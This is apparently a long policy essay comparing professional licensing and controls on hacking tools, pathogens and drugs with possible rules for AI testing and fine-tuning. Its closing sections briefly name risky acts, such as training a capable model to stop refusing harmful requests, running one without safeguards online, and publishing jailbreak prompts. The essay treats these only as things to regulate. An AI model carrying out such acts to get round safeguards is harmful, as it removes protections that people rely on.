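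California's AB 2497 originally included dry needling too. Acupuncture associations and schools campaigned against it, and legislators removed the provision in May 2026. The amended bill still listed "intramuscular manual therapy" among the treatments physical therapists could use. Washington's attorney general had given that phrase as another name for dry needling, so the amendment might have left room for a new argument in court. But the bill failed in the state Assembly on 28 May. CalMatters' *AB 2497* (2026) records 26 votes in favour and 19 against, short of the 41 needed to pass the 80-member chamber.

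Most states now permit dry needling. In *State Laws and Regulations Governing Dry Needling* (2024), the American Physical Therapy Association counted four states that prohibited it and seven whose laws did not mention it. The four were California, Hawaii, New York and Oregon, but Oregon will no longer prohibit it once its new law takes effect.

Acupuncture Today's *The Same Needle in Court*, written for acupuncturists, accepts that their attempts to stop other professions from using needles have mostly failed, and argues that they should campaign for higher training standards instead. Some states let physical therapists start needling after about 24 hours of additional training, while others require several hundred supervised patient sessions. Serious injuries seem to be rare. In a survey of trained physiotherapists, about one treatment in five caused a minor problem such as bruising, and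 none caused a major one. A 2024 report described four young women whose lungs collapsed after needling of the neck and shoulder. Acupuncturists have an interest in making entry harder, but a training requirement is still easier to justify than a ban, because it addresses the cause of those injuries and a competent physical therapist can meet it.

### Whether limits on roles protect patients

The best evidence on scope of practice concerns nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and treatment. Some US states let them work independently, while others require a physician to supervise or collaborate with them.

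*Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians* (Mundinger, Kane and colleagues, 2000) reports a randomised trial in New York. The trial recruited patients who had come to an emergency department or urgent-care clinic and had no regular doctor, and assigned them to a nurse practitioner or a physician for continuing care. Both groups of clinicians had the same authority to prescribe, refer and admit patients. Of the patients who kept their first appointment, 806 saw nurse practitioners and 510 saw physicians.

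After six months, the researchers found no significant difference in the patients' overall health, or in test results for those with diabetes or asthma. Among patients with high blood pressure, the average lower reading was slightly better in the nurse practitioners' group (82) than in the physicians' group (85). Patients rated physicians slightly higher on one of four measures of satisfaction. Random assignment is strong evidence that the patients in the two groups were alike at the start. However, only seven nurse practitioners took part, all at a single clinic, and the lead author was dean of the university's nursing school.

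Chan and Chen (2022) found a less favourable result in *The Productivity of Professions*. They studied about 1.1 million visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which had recently allowed nurse practitioners to work without a physician's supervision. Because departments tend to send sicker patients to physicians, Chan and Chen relied on daily changes in how many nurse practitioners were on duty, which were unrelated to patients' condition. If patients who came on days with more nurse practitioners did worse, the type of clinician was a likely cause.

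By this method, treatment by a nurse practitioner instead of a physician lengthened the visit by 11% and raised preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days by 20%. The gap was larger for complicated cases. But the differences within each profession were larger than the average difference between them. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time.

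The studies reached different results mainly because they examined different kinds of work. The trial's patients needed routine care over several months, and a clinician who was unsure could look something up or call the patient back. In an emergency department, clinicians have to decide within hours about people they have never met.

The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. Suppose 2% of physicians' patients had a preventable admission, and nurse practitioners raised that rate by a fifth, to 2.4%. About 19 of the nurse practitioners' 806 patients would then have a preventable admission, instead of 16. Nobody could tell three additional admissions from chance. With a million visits, the same difference in rates would be easy to detect.

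A 2018 Cochrane review, *Nurses as Substitutes for Doctors in Primary Care* by Laurant and colleagues, supports the trial's result for ordinary care. It combined 18 randomised trials and concluded that care by suitably trained nurses probably leads to similar or better health for most conditions. Patients were slightly more satisfied with nurses, whose consultations were probably longer. The review covered primary care, so it doesn't contradict the emergency-department study.

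Together, these studies support limits based on task difficulty more than a general rule that physicians must supervise nurse practitioners. They also show that a professional title is a crude measure of skill, since always choosing the physician would mean choosing the weaker clinician in more than a third of random pairs. But both groups in each study had licences and years of training, so the results don't show what would happen if people with no qualifications did the same work.

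### When a profession polices its competitors

Practitioners usually run licensing boards because they understand the work. Washington's physical therapy board, for example, has four physical therapists, one physical therapist assistant and one member of the public. But practitioners may also lose income if the board allows others to do the work.

This conflict reached the US Supreme Court in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Beauty salons and mall kiosks in North Carolina had begun whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices rather than harm to customers. The board, six of whose eight members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and others to stop. The whiteners stopped, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the board of illegally suppressing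 competition.

The board argued that it was a state agency, and that antitrust law doesn't apply to a state acting as a regulator. The court rejected this argument six to three. If people who are active in a market control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only when the state actively supervises it, which requires that somebody without a stake in the market be able to review and veto its decisions. The dissenting judges objected that states had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners for more than a century, and that the ruling would make it unclear how many practitioners a board could have.

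In October 2015, four physical therapists and two patients brought a similar antitrust claim against North Carolina's acupuncture board, which had sent letters telling physical therapists to stop dry needling. A federal judge relied on the dental case to let the suit continue. The acupuncture board settled in 2019, after losing in the state's Supreme Court. APTA's *North Carolina PTs Get Decisive Dry Needling Win* (2019) reports that the board accepted dry needling as part of physical therapy in the state. The board also paid a six-figure sum, according to Acupuncture Today.

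Antitrust law has less effect when a profession persuades the legislature instead of acting through its own board. In California, acupuncturists opposed the needling provision of AB 2497. Groups representing orthopaedic surgeons, radiologists and other physicians opposed provisions that would have let physical therapists prescribe certain painkillers and use ultrasound scans. Each group knew the risks of the work it was defending, but each also had business to lose. Outsiders can't easily tell whether concern about safety or about business mattered more, so legislators need evidence from someone who does not compete for the same patients.

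### Legal advice and freedom of speech

A rule that limits who may insert a needle restricts a physical act. But lawyers mostly work with words, so a rule against practising law without a licence may restrict speech that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.

Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train people who aren't lawyers to help New Yorkers sued for debt. Such cases make up about a quarter of all lawsuits in the state's courts. In 70% to 90% of them, defendants never respond and lose automatically, sometimes over debts they don't owe. New York offers a one-page response form with boxes to tick, but the choices include terms such as "laches" and "unconscionable". Upsolve's volunteers would have used a guide reviewed by experts to advise people, for free, on which boxes to tick. One of them, the Rev. John Udo-Okon, is a pastor in the South Bronx whose parishioners already asked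 him for this kind of help.

Everyone involved agreed that this would be the unlicensed practice of law, for which a court can hold a person in contempt. Upsolve sued before starting the programme, and in 2022 a federal judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing its rules against the group. The judge saw the rules as restricting speech because of its content, and such restrictions must pass strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive.

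The Second Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed about the test in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). It accepted that the rules restricted speech, because the volunteers would only talk to people about a form. But it held that the rules were neutral about the content of that speech, so the state had to meet only a lower standard called intermediate scrutiny. That standard requires a law to serve an important public interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

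Judge Lewis Kaplan applied this standard in March 2026 and dismissed the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) excerpts his reasoning. New York lets anyone speak publicly about the law, so Upsolve could post its whole training guide online. The state restricts only advice to a particular person about that person's case, where bad advice is most likely to do harm. Volunteers could also qualify for an exemption after two semesters of law school if an approved, lawyer-run programme supervised them.

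Kaplan considered it irrelevant whether Upsolve's volunteers would give good advice. He wrote that a court must judge the rule by the general type of activity, not by its effect on one careful group. He accepted that a short training course might protect clients well enough, but left that choice to the legislature. This makes a role rule very hard for a competent outsider to challenge, because proof of competence does not help.

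Critics think the ruling required too little of the state. The Institute for Justice, which represents Upsolve, objects that under Kaplan's reasoning no evidence could ever show that a licensing law like New York's restricts too much speech. The Supreme Court declined to review the 2025 decision, and the case has returned to the appeals court. In *Amicus Brief*, written for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Shapiro says the main question is now whether New York must produce evidence that advice like Upsolve's harms anyone. The libertarian Cato Institute adds in its *Upsolve v. James* that established lawyers historically promoted these rules to limit competition.

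Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* points out that advocates for low-income consumers took both sides of the dispute. A group of legal-services and civil rights organisations supported the state, while the NAACP supported Upsolve, so the dispute does not simply set lawyers against the poor. People who can't afford a lawyer are the most likely to be defrauded by a dishonest adviser, but they also have the most to gain from an honest one. Since most defendants in these cases now get no help and lose by default, a supervised pilot of Upsolve's programme would probably have been more informative than four years of litigation.

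### Complaints, licences, employers and insurers

Licensing boards mostly rely on complaints from patients, clients, colleagues and competitors, and rarely watch professionals at work. A board can investigate a complaint and, if it finds misconduct, issue a warning, require more training, or suspend or revoke the licence.

Boards have less power over people who never had a licence. A board can send them letters telling them to stop, and prosecutors or courts can act if the letters fail. In New York, the attorney general can sue anyone who practises law unlawfully. Even letters to licensed people do not always settle a dispute. In Kansas, physical therapists learned dry needling on courses in other states, and the state's medical regulator investigated and told them to stop. Two of them hired lawyers, who concluded that the technique was within their scope of practice. According to the Federation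 of State Boards of Physical Therapy's *Getting to the Point* (2016), the regulator eventually set up a committee and called a meeting with acupuncturists and chiropractors.

Employers and insurers do much of the everyday enforcement. A hospital checks a surgeon's licence before hiring her and decides which operations she may perform there. Ontario's Act allows a regulator investigating a professional to share information with the public hospital where that person works. Health insurers can refuse to pay for a treatment by someone outside the authorised professions, and malpractice insurers can refuse to cover it. APTA's list of state laws therefore advises physical therapists to check the requirements of their workplace and whoever pays for the treatment, as well as the law.

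These checks often work faster than a disciplinary hearing, because a professional who can't get insurance or a job may have to stop work at once. But a practitioner who works alone for cash can avoid both employers and health insurers, and a patient may not realise that a treatment went wrong, or may blame the illness.

### How far the comparison with AI applies

A government that wanted to restrict AI testing and fine-tuning could copy any of the three designs. Protecting a title such as "frontier AI evaluator" would help companies and officials find competent testers, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running a dangerous test. Reserving the whole field would stop Ruth, the doctoral student who wanted to test a model in Zulu, along with any business that checks its own chatbot for harmful answers.

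A list like Ontario's fits better. It might include training a highly capable model to stop refusing harmful requests, or running one without safeguards while it is connected to the internet. Several kinds of organisation could qualify to perform each act. A senior evaluator could delegate test runs to junior staff, but not the decision to switch off the safeguards. An emergency exception could cover teams investigating an attack. The dispute over dry needling is a reason to define these acts by what someone does to the model, since attackers and defenders can both call their work research. Fine-tuning that looks harmless but adds a dangerous skill would be harder to list. A general clause about foreseeable harm might cover some of it, with the same uncertainty as in Ontario.

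If established testing firms controlled admission to the profession, they would have the same incentive to exclude competitors as North Carolina's dentists. Developers already choose most of their own evaluators. In the United States, requiring a licence to run a hazardous test would probably be easier to defend than requiring one to publish the results, just as New York can restrict Upsolve's individual advice but not its guide.

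The comparison is weakest for enforcement. A patient knows who treated them and can complain, but a hospital whose computers fail in a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone who retrained it. Treatment mostly happens in one place under one board, whereas someone abroad can download a model and use it against victims in a dozen countries. Losing a licence hurts professionals because they need clients, employers and insurers, and it would hurt a firm that tests models for a living for the same reason. An attacker needs none of these, may never have applied for a licence, and would still have the model weights if a regulator revoked it.

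## Licensing in security, biology and controlled drugs

Medical and legal licensing mainly protects clients from incompetent or dishonest practitioners. Licensing for hacking tools, dangerous pathogens and controlled drugs also has to guard against people who want to do harm, which makes it a closer comparison for AI.

| Regime | What triggers the rule | Main exemptions | How officials check |
|---|---|---|---|
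| US export rule on hacking tools | Sending a listed tool or technology to a foreign country or person | Published material, technical information sent to get a flaw fixed, and most exports to friendly countries | Licence applications, and exporters' own checks on their customers |
| Singapore's licence for penetration testing | Selling the service to others | Tests by a company's own staff or a related company | Background checks, client records and security certificates |
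| US select-agent programme | Possessing, using or transferring a listed germ or toxin | Diagnostic laboratories that report and dispose of samples, and small amounts of toxin | Registration, FBI checks and inspections |
| US drug registration | Making, supplying, prescribing or studying a listed drug | Patients with prescriptions, and employees of registered firms | Inventories, order forms and inspections |

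### Hacking tools: the 2015 US proposal

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls among about 40 countries on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013, after European companies had sold surveillance software to repressive governments, the members agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software". They defined this as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The definition fits most working exploits, including those that defenders write.

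The Wassenaar Arrangement's members controlled the systems used to create, deliver or direct intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed applying these controls in the United States. Exporters would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada. BIS confirmed that the controls covered some penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It planned to refuse licences by default for any tool with "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

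Under the proposal, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product and wrote an exploit to prove it might have needed an export licence to email the details to the company. The researcher would not have needed one to post the details online, because US export rules don't cover published software and technology. The proposal could therefore have made it legally riskier to report a flaw privately than to publish it where attackers could see it.

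Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the company would need thousands of licences, and perhaps tens of thousands. Its engineers work in many countries, so the controls might have covered their emails, bug-tracking systems and even conversations in person. BIS had said that information about a vulnerability would not be controlled, but Google thought it sometimes would be. EFF (2015), a digital-rights group, noted that Britain's version of the controls did not affect vulnerability reporting or fuzzing, a routine way to find bugs by feeding a program malformed data. Some of the problem therefore came from the US drafting rather than the international agreement.

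BIS received almost 300 comments. According to its account in the Federal Register (2021), many commenters argued that the controls described the wrong items, burdened legitimate business and could cripple security research. The US government dropped the proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

### The later rule on hacking tools

In 2017 the members narrowed the controls to focus on "command and control" tools, which direct intrusion software, and excluded technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident. BIS adopted the new text in a rule that took effect in March 2022. The rule includes a standing permission to export without applying for a licence, depending on the recipient and the use. The table below simplifies the current conditions in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

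| Recipient or use | Does the standing permission apply? |
|---|---|
| Most private companies and friendly governments | Yes |
| A private company in a country of concern, such as China | Only if it is a US company's subsidiary, a bank, an insurer or a medical institution, or if the export is for reporting a flaw or responding to an incident |
| A government body in a country of concern | No, apart from narrow exceptions for investigating and responding to incidents in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
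| Anyone in a country under the strictest US controls, such as North Korea | No |
| Any recipient, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission | No |

The first four rows are role rules, and the last is a function rule. The exporter doesn't have to prove that every customer is honest, but it can't ignore signs that one isn't. It may also have to investigate who owns a customer, because "government" can include an electricity company in which a foreign state controls a quarter of the votes. The rule is more lenient towards foreigners inside the United States. A US security firm can generally share a controlled tool with a Chinese employee there, whereas the June 2026 order against Anthropic would have required a licence for such sharing.

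BIS amended the rule in May 2022. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains that one change closed a possible loophole for tools that qualified under a separate permission for encryption products. That permission had no ban on unauthorised use, so BIS added one.

BIS expected the new rule to have little effect on legitimate work because its scope was limited. The best-known enforcement of the 2013 controls has been in Europe, against companies that sell surveillance tools. Italy revoked the spyware maker Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher in 2023 over unlicensed sales to Turkey. Both firms had offices, contracts and government customers, which gave investigators many more leads than they would have on a criminal who writes malware at home and sells it on an anonymous forum.

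### Penetration testing in Singapore

Singapore licenses penetration testing as a service to clients. The *Cybersecurity Act 2018* defines penetration testing as evaluating a computer system's security by searching for weaknesses and "compromising" its defences. The definition includes showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and tricking staff to see whether they would let an intruder in.

A person needs a licence only to provide this service to others as a business, or to advertise it. A bank's security team doesn't need one to attack the bank's computers, and neither does a company that tests a related company's computers. This exemption makes the rule much easier to apply, because the regulator can look for advertisements, contracts and invoices without examining everyone who runs a scanning tool. A hobbyist who works for free doesn't need a licence either, though breaking into someone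 else's computer is still a crime under a separate law.

The licensing officer can refuse a licence to anyone who is not "fit and proper", such as someone convicted of fraud. Licensed firms must record each client, the person who did the work, the date and the type of service, and keep the records for at least three years. Working without a licence can bring a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both. An unlicensed tester also can't sue a client who refuses to pay, which gives the tester a reason to get a licence even if the regulator never notices the business.

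Singapore began licensing cybersecurity service providers in April 2022. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022) explains that the agency started with penetration testing and security monitoring because both can give outsiders deep access to a client's systems. Freelancers and resellers need licences too. The fee was S$500 for an individual and S$1,000 for a business, with half off in the first year.

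The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) adds a security certificate requirement, which existing licence holders must meet by 31 December 2026. Small firms and individuals complained about the burden and asked for an easier route, which the agency agreed to study. The agency dropped a plan to require a data protection certificate as well, after respondents objected that penetration testers handle little personal data. It also extended the licence from two years to five.

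There is little public evidence on whether the scheme has made clients safer. The agency's 2026 note reports broad support from the 17 organisations and individuals who responded, but gives no figures on misconduct, prosecutions or the quality of tests. Certificates and client records probably deter careless firms more than criminals, because criminals don't need clients.

AI may also reduce the number of tests the licence covers. A company that once hired a testing firm can now have its own staff run a model such as GPT-6 Cyber. On a natural reading of the Act, the staff need no licence, although the model may do most of the work the firm did. Singapore could respond by treating the supply of such a model as a licensable service, and it would then have a few large suppliers to supervise.

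### Dangerous pathogens: rules based on a list

In 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail from a US supplier. He was convicted of fraud for misleading the supplier, but no law stopped a private person from owning the bacteria. Congress responded with controls on transfers. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, it extended the controls to possession and use.

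The Federal Select Agent Program now lists about 60 germs and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register the material, the rooms and the planned work. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The law excludes several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives and most nationals of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. Inspectors visit the laboratories and may arrive unannounced.

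A hospital laboratory that finds anthrax in a patient's sample doesn't have to register if it reports the finding and promptly transfers or destroys the sample. Scientists may hold small quantities of some toxins without registering, such as up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin. An inspector can apply most of these rules without knowing a scientist's intent, because a laboratory test can show whether a freezer contains a listed germ.

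The programme also has a function rule, which requires registered laboratories to get special approval for certain experiments, such as making a listed germ resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Even a scientist who has passed every background check can't do this work without that approval.

Regulators used these powers in 2007, when they suspended select-agent research at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report a worker's infection. The university later paid a $1 million penalty. But registration does not guarantee competent work. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that a registered army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had over the years sent nearly 200 laboratories live anthrax spores that it believed were dead. Its method of killing the spores was unreliable, and its tests missed the live ones. The government later added rules on how laboratories must kill dangerous germs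 and confirm that they are dead.

Checks on individuals also have limits. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before trial. His job required access to anthrax, so a list of approved people would probably have included him.

### Gain-of-function research: rules based on the expected result

A list of germs is less useful when the danger comes from altering a germ. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had changed H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research, but taken literally, the term also covers safe and routine experiments, such as adapting a virus to grow well enough to make a vaccine.

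The US government therefore tried to define dangerous research by its likely result. In 2014 it paused funding for work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses if scientists could reasonably expect the work to make the virus more harmful or transmissible in mammals. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review of projects "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use enhanced versions of germs that could cause a pandemic. The review had exceptions for developing vaccines and monitoring natural outbreaks. Only a few projects went through the review. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the policy set no standard for "reasonably anticipated".

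The missing standard matters because scientists do experiments whose results they can't predict. Suppose each of 20 experiments has a 5% chance of producing a more transmissible virus. A reviewer could honestly say of each one that she does not expect this result. Yet if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one experiment will produce such a virus is 64%.

Experts can also disagree about an experiment after it is finished. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded work at China's Wuhan Institute of Virology in which mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said the project had not met the definition for special review, because nobody had shown that the original bat viruses infected humans. Critics judged the project by the sicker mice, while NIH was applying a test of what the scientists could have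 expected beforehand.

The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His executive order defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven results, such as making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or changing which species it infects. Because the definition includes work that "achieves" such a result, it can cover an accidental discovery.

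The order suspended federal funding for such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. It ended federal funding for such research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. This second restriction is a role rule based on location. A scientist who violates the order, or her employer, can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. That penalty matters less to a privately funded laboratory, so the order also asked officials for a strategy to cover work without federal money.

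The White House science office had 120 days to write the replacement policy and missed the deadline in September 2025. In the meantime, funding agencies had to apply the order's definition. NIH asked its grant holders to check their projects for dangerous work, and in the summer of 2025 it moved to suspend dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis research can involve drug-resistant bacteria, and resistance is one of the seven results listed in the definition. But people disagreed about whether ordinary tuberculosis experiments could have the "significant" consequences the definition also requires.

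The select-agent list misses many dangerous experiments, but a laboratory usually knows whether the list applies to it. A rule based on an experiment's expected results matches the danger more closely, but scientists and officials argue about what those results will be. Developers face the same difficulty when they screen fine-tuning data.

### Controlled drugs: a table of permitted activities

US drug law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I contains drugs such as heroin and LSD, which the government considers to have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Schedules II to V contain drugs with medical uses, in descending order of their potential for abuse. Anyone who makes, supplies, prescribes or studies controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), unless an exemption applies. Patients need not register to possess drugs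 they have been prescribed, nor must a registered firm's employees register to handle controlled drugs as part of their jobs.

The DEA registers people and organisations for a type of activity. A table of "coincident activities" in its regulations lists what else each kind of registrant may do without registering again. These are some of its entries, simplified.

| Registered activity | Further activities allowed |
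|---|---|
| Manufacturing drugs in Schedules II to V | Distributing the same drugs; chemical analysis and preclinical research with them |
| Research with a Schedule I drug | Making or importing that drug, if the approved research plan includes it; supplying it to other registered researchers and analysts |
| Research with drugs in Schedules II to V | Chemical analysis and teaching; importing the drugs for research; making them, if the application said so and the purpose is not to develop a dosage form |
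| Chemical analysis | Making and importing drugs for analysis or teaching; supplying them to registered researchers and analysts |
| Dispensing, for example by doctors and pharmacies | Research and teaching with the drugs the registration covers |

A chemist registered for analysis may make a small amount of LSD to compare with a police sample, but she may not give it to volunteers in a clinical trial. A Schedule I researcher could run the trial if the government had approved her research plan. The table determines much of what each may do with the same drug. This works because the activities are easy to tell apart and each permission specifies the drugs it covers.

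The DEA checks compliance largely by counting. Registrants must keep records of what they receive, use and supply, and take an inventory at least every two years. Orders for drugs in Schedules I and II require a special form or its electronic equivalent. If a laboratory received 100 grams of a drug and used 60, an inspector should find 40 in the safe. If there are only 30, the inspector has a reason to investigate, even if nobody knows who took the other 10 or why.

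The system has burdened legitimate research. For about half a century, the University of Mississippi was the only legal source of cannabis for US researchers, and the DEA didn't approve other growers until 2021. Scientists have also complained for years about delays in registering for Schedule I research. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 created a faster registration route for some government-funded or government-approved studies.

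Good records also did not prevent the opioid epidemic. Between 2006 and 2012, registered companies supplied about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills in the United States. Manufacturers and distributors reported their shipments to the DEA, so officials could see that some small towns were receiving implausible numbers of pills. The companies kept shipping, and the government was slow to stop them.

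Chemists can evade a list of drugs by slightly altering a molecule. A 1986 law treats a substance as a Schedule I drug if it has a similar structure and effect to one already in Schedule I or II, but only if it is intended for human consumption. Sellers responded by labelling packets "not for human consumption". The 2025 law instead placed a whole family of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, defined by their chemical structure, which a laboratory can test without anyone having to decide whether the seller's label was honest.

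### Whether a government can restrict a published technique

A government that controls a tool or a pathogen may also want to control the instructions for making it. In the United States, a ban on publishing those instructions can be challenged under the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how courts might apply the amendment to AI research, partly by looking at earlier disputes over encryption and nuclear weapons.

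In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish his encryption program and a paper explaining it. The government classed encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, so he needed a licence to put the program online. He sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed on speech before it happens. A federal court agreed, and so did the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 1999, though it limited its ruling to source code, which programmers can read and discuss.

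*Bernstein* is not a binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the panel could do so. Later courts have often treated code as partly speech while letting governments regulate what it does. In 2001, another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from publishing a program for unlocking DVDs, though the program stayed widely available.

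Nuclear secrecy is stricter, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information on how to design or make nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private scientist who has never worked for the government. In 1979 a federal judge used the Act to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Mark and Scher point out that no higher court has decided whether this kind of secrecy is constitutional.

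Scientists have sometimes kept research secret without a law requiring it. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German physicists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which was hard to obtain. The secrecy may have slowed the German programme, but it depended on a small group of physicists who knew one another and agreed on the danger.

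The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two bird flu teams, to get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a scientific paper can be an export.

For AI, Mark and Scher expect courts to distinguish between research and model weights. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them like other texts. Weights are more like object code, because they give instructions to a computer and express no idea that people could read. A law against releasing certain weights would therefore probably be easier to defend than one against publishing a paper on how to train them.

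To stop a publication, the government would have to show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. The two researchers wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, which would make such damage hard to prove. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can do real harm, but not that publishing any particular technique would cause a disaster. A licensing system for models would face a less demanding test if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and required the government to justify each refusal. Congress would have to create the system, because no federal agency now has the power to do so.

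Mark and Scher consider both policies sound. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI. But they acknowledge practical problems. Much of the basic physics behind the atomic bomb was public before the war, but uranium and the plants to enrich it were scarce. By contrast, an AI researcher can share a method from a personal computer, and a reader may be able to try it on one. Prosecutors may also hesitate to bring a case, because a trial could reveal more of the secret.

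### Materials, sites, services and methods

These cases mostly support the idea that rules on scarce materials, known sites or paid services are easier to enforce than rules on methods. Inspectors can look for anthrax in a freezer or count the pills in a safe, and Singapore can find testing firms through their advertisements. By contrast, BIS had to abandon its first attempt to control research on intrusion, and officials still disagree about which experiments count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

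Registration does not always work. Dugway and the opioid distributors were registered, so the authorities knew who they were, but still failed to prevent serious mistakes and abuses. Governments can also restrict a method when the people who use it depend on them for something else, such as a grant. A university that relies on NIH money has good reason to stop a suspended experiment even if it thinks the definition is wrong. Most people who retrain AI models have no federal grant, so the government can't influence them this way.

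| Part of AI access | Closest comparison | What an enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Large clusters of advanced chips | A controlled drug | Trace sales and require data centres to report large customers |
| Unreleased weights | A listed germ in a registered laboratory | Limit who can reach them, and inspect the security |
| Dangerous tests on a developer's or institute's premises | Work in a registered laboratory | Inspect the isolation and monitoring, and suspend the tests |
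| Hosted models, fine-tuning services and paid evaluations | Penetration testing for clients | Vet customers or suppliers, keep records and withdraw access |
| Jailbreak prompts, training recipes and evaluation methods | A published technique | Delay publication, or persuade researchers to leave out details |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to a scarce material. But fine-tuning needs so few of them that a limit low enough to cover it would also restrict many people who use chips for ordinary purposes.

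Hosted services could organise permissions in a similar way to the rules on drug research. A company approved to test its clients' networks could also get permission to write exploits for those tests, but not to fine-tune the model or give clients direct access. The developer could enforce those two limits through the account's settings, but could not use the settings to ensure that each client had agreed to the test.

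Before a developer releases a model's weights, a government can inspect the few places that hold them, as it can with a dangerous pathogen. After release, a ban on possessing the weights would be about as hard to enforce as a ban on a published article. A licence requirement for the most dangerous models would therefore have to apply before release.
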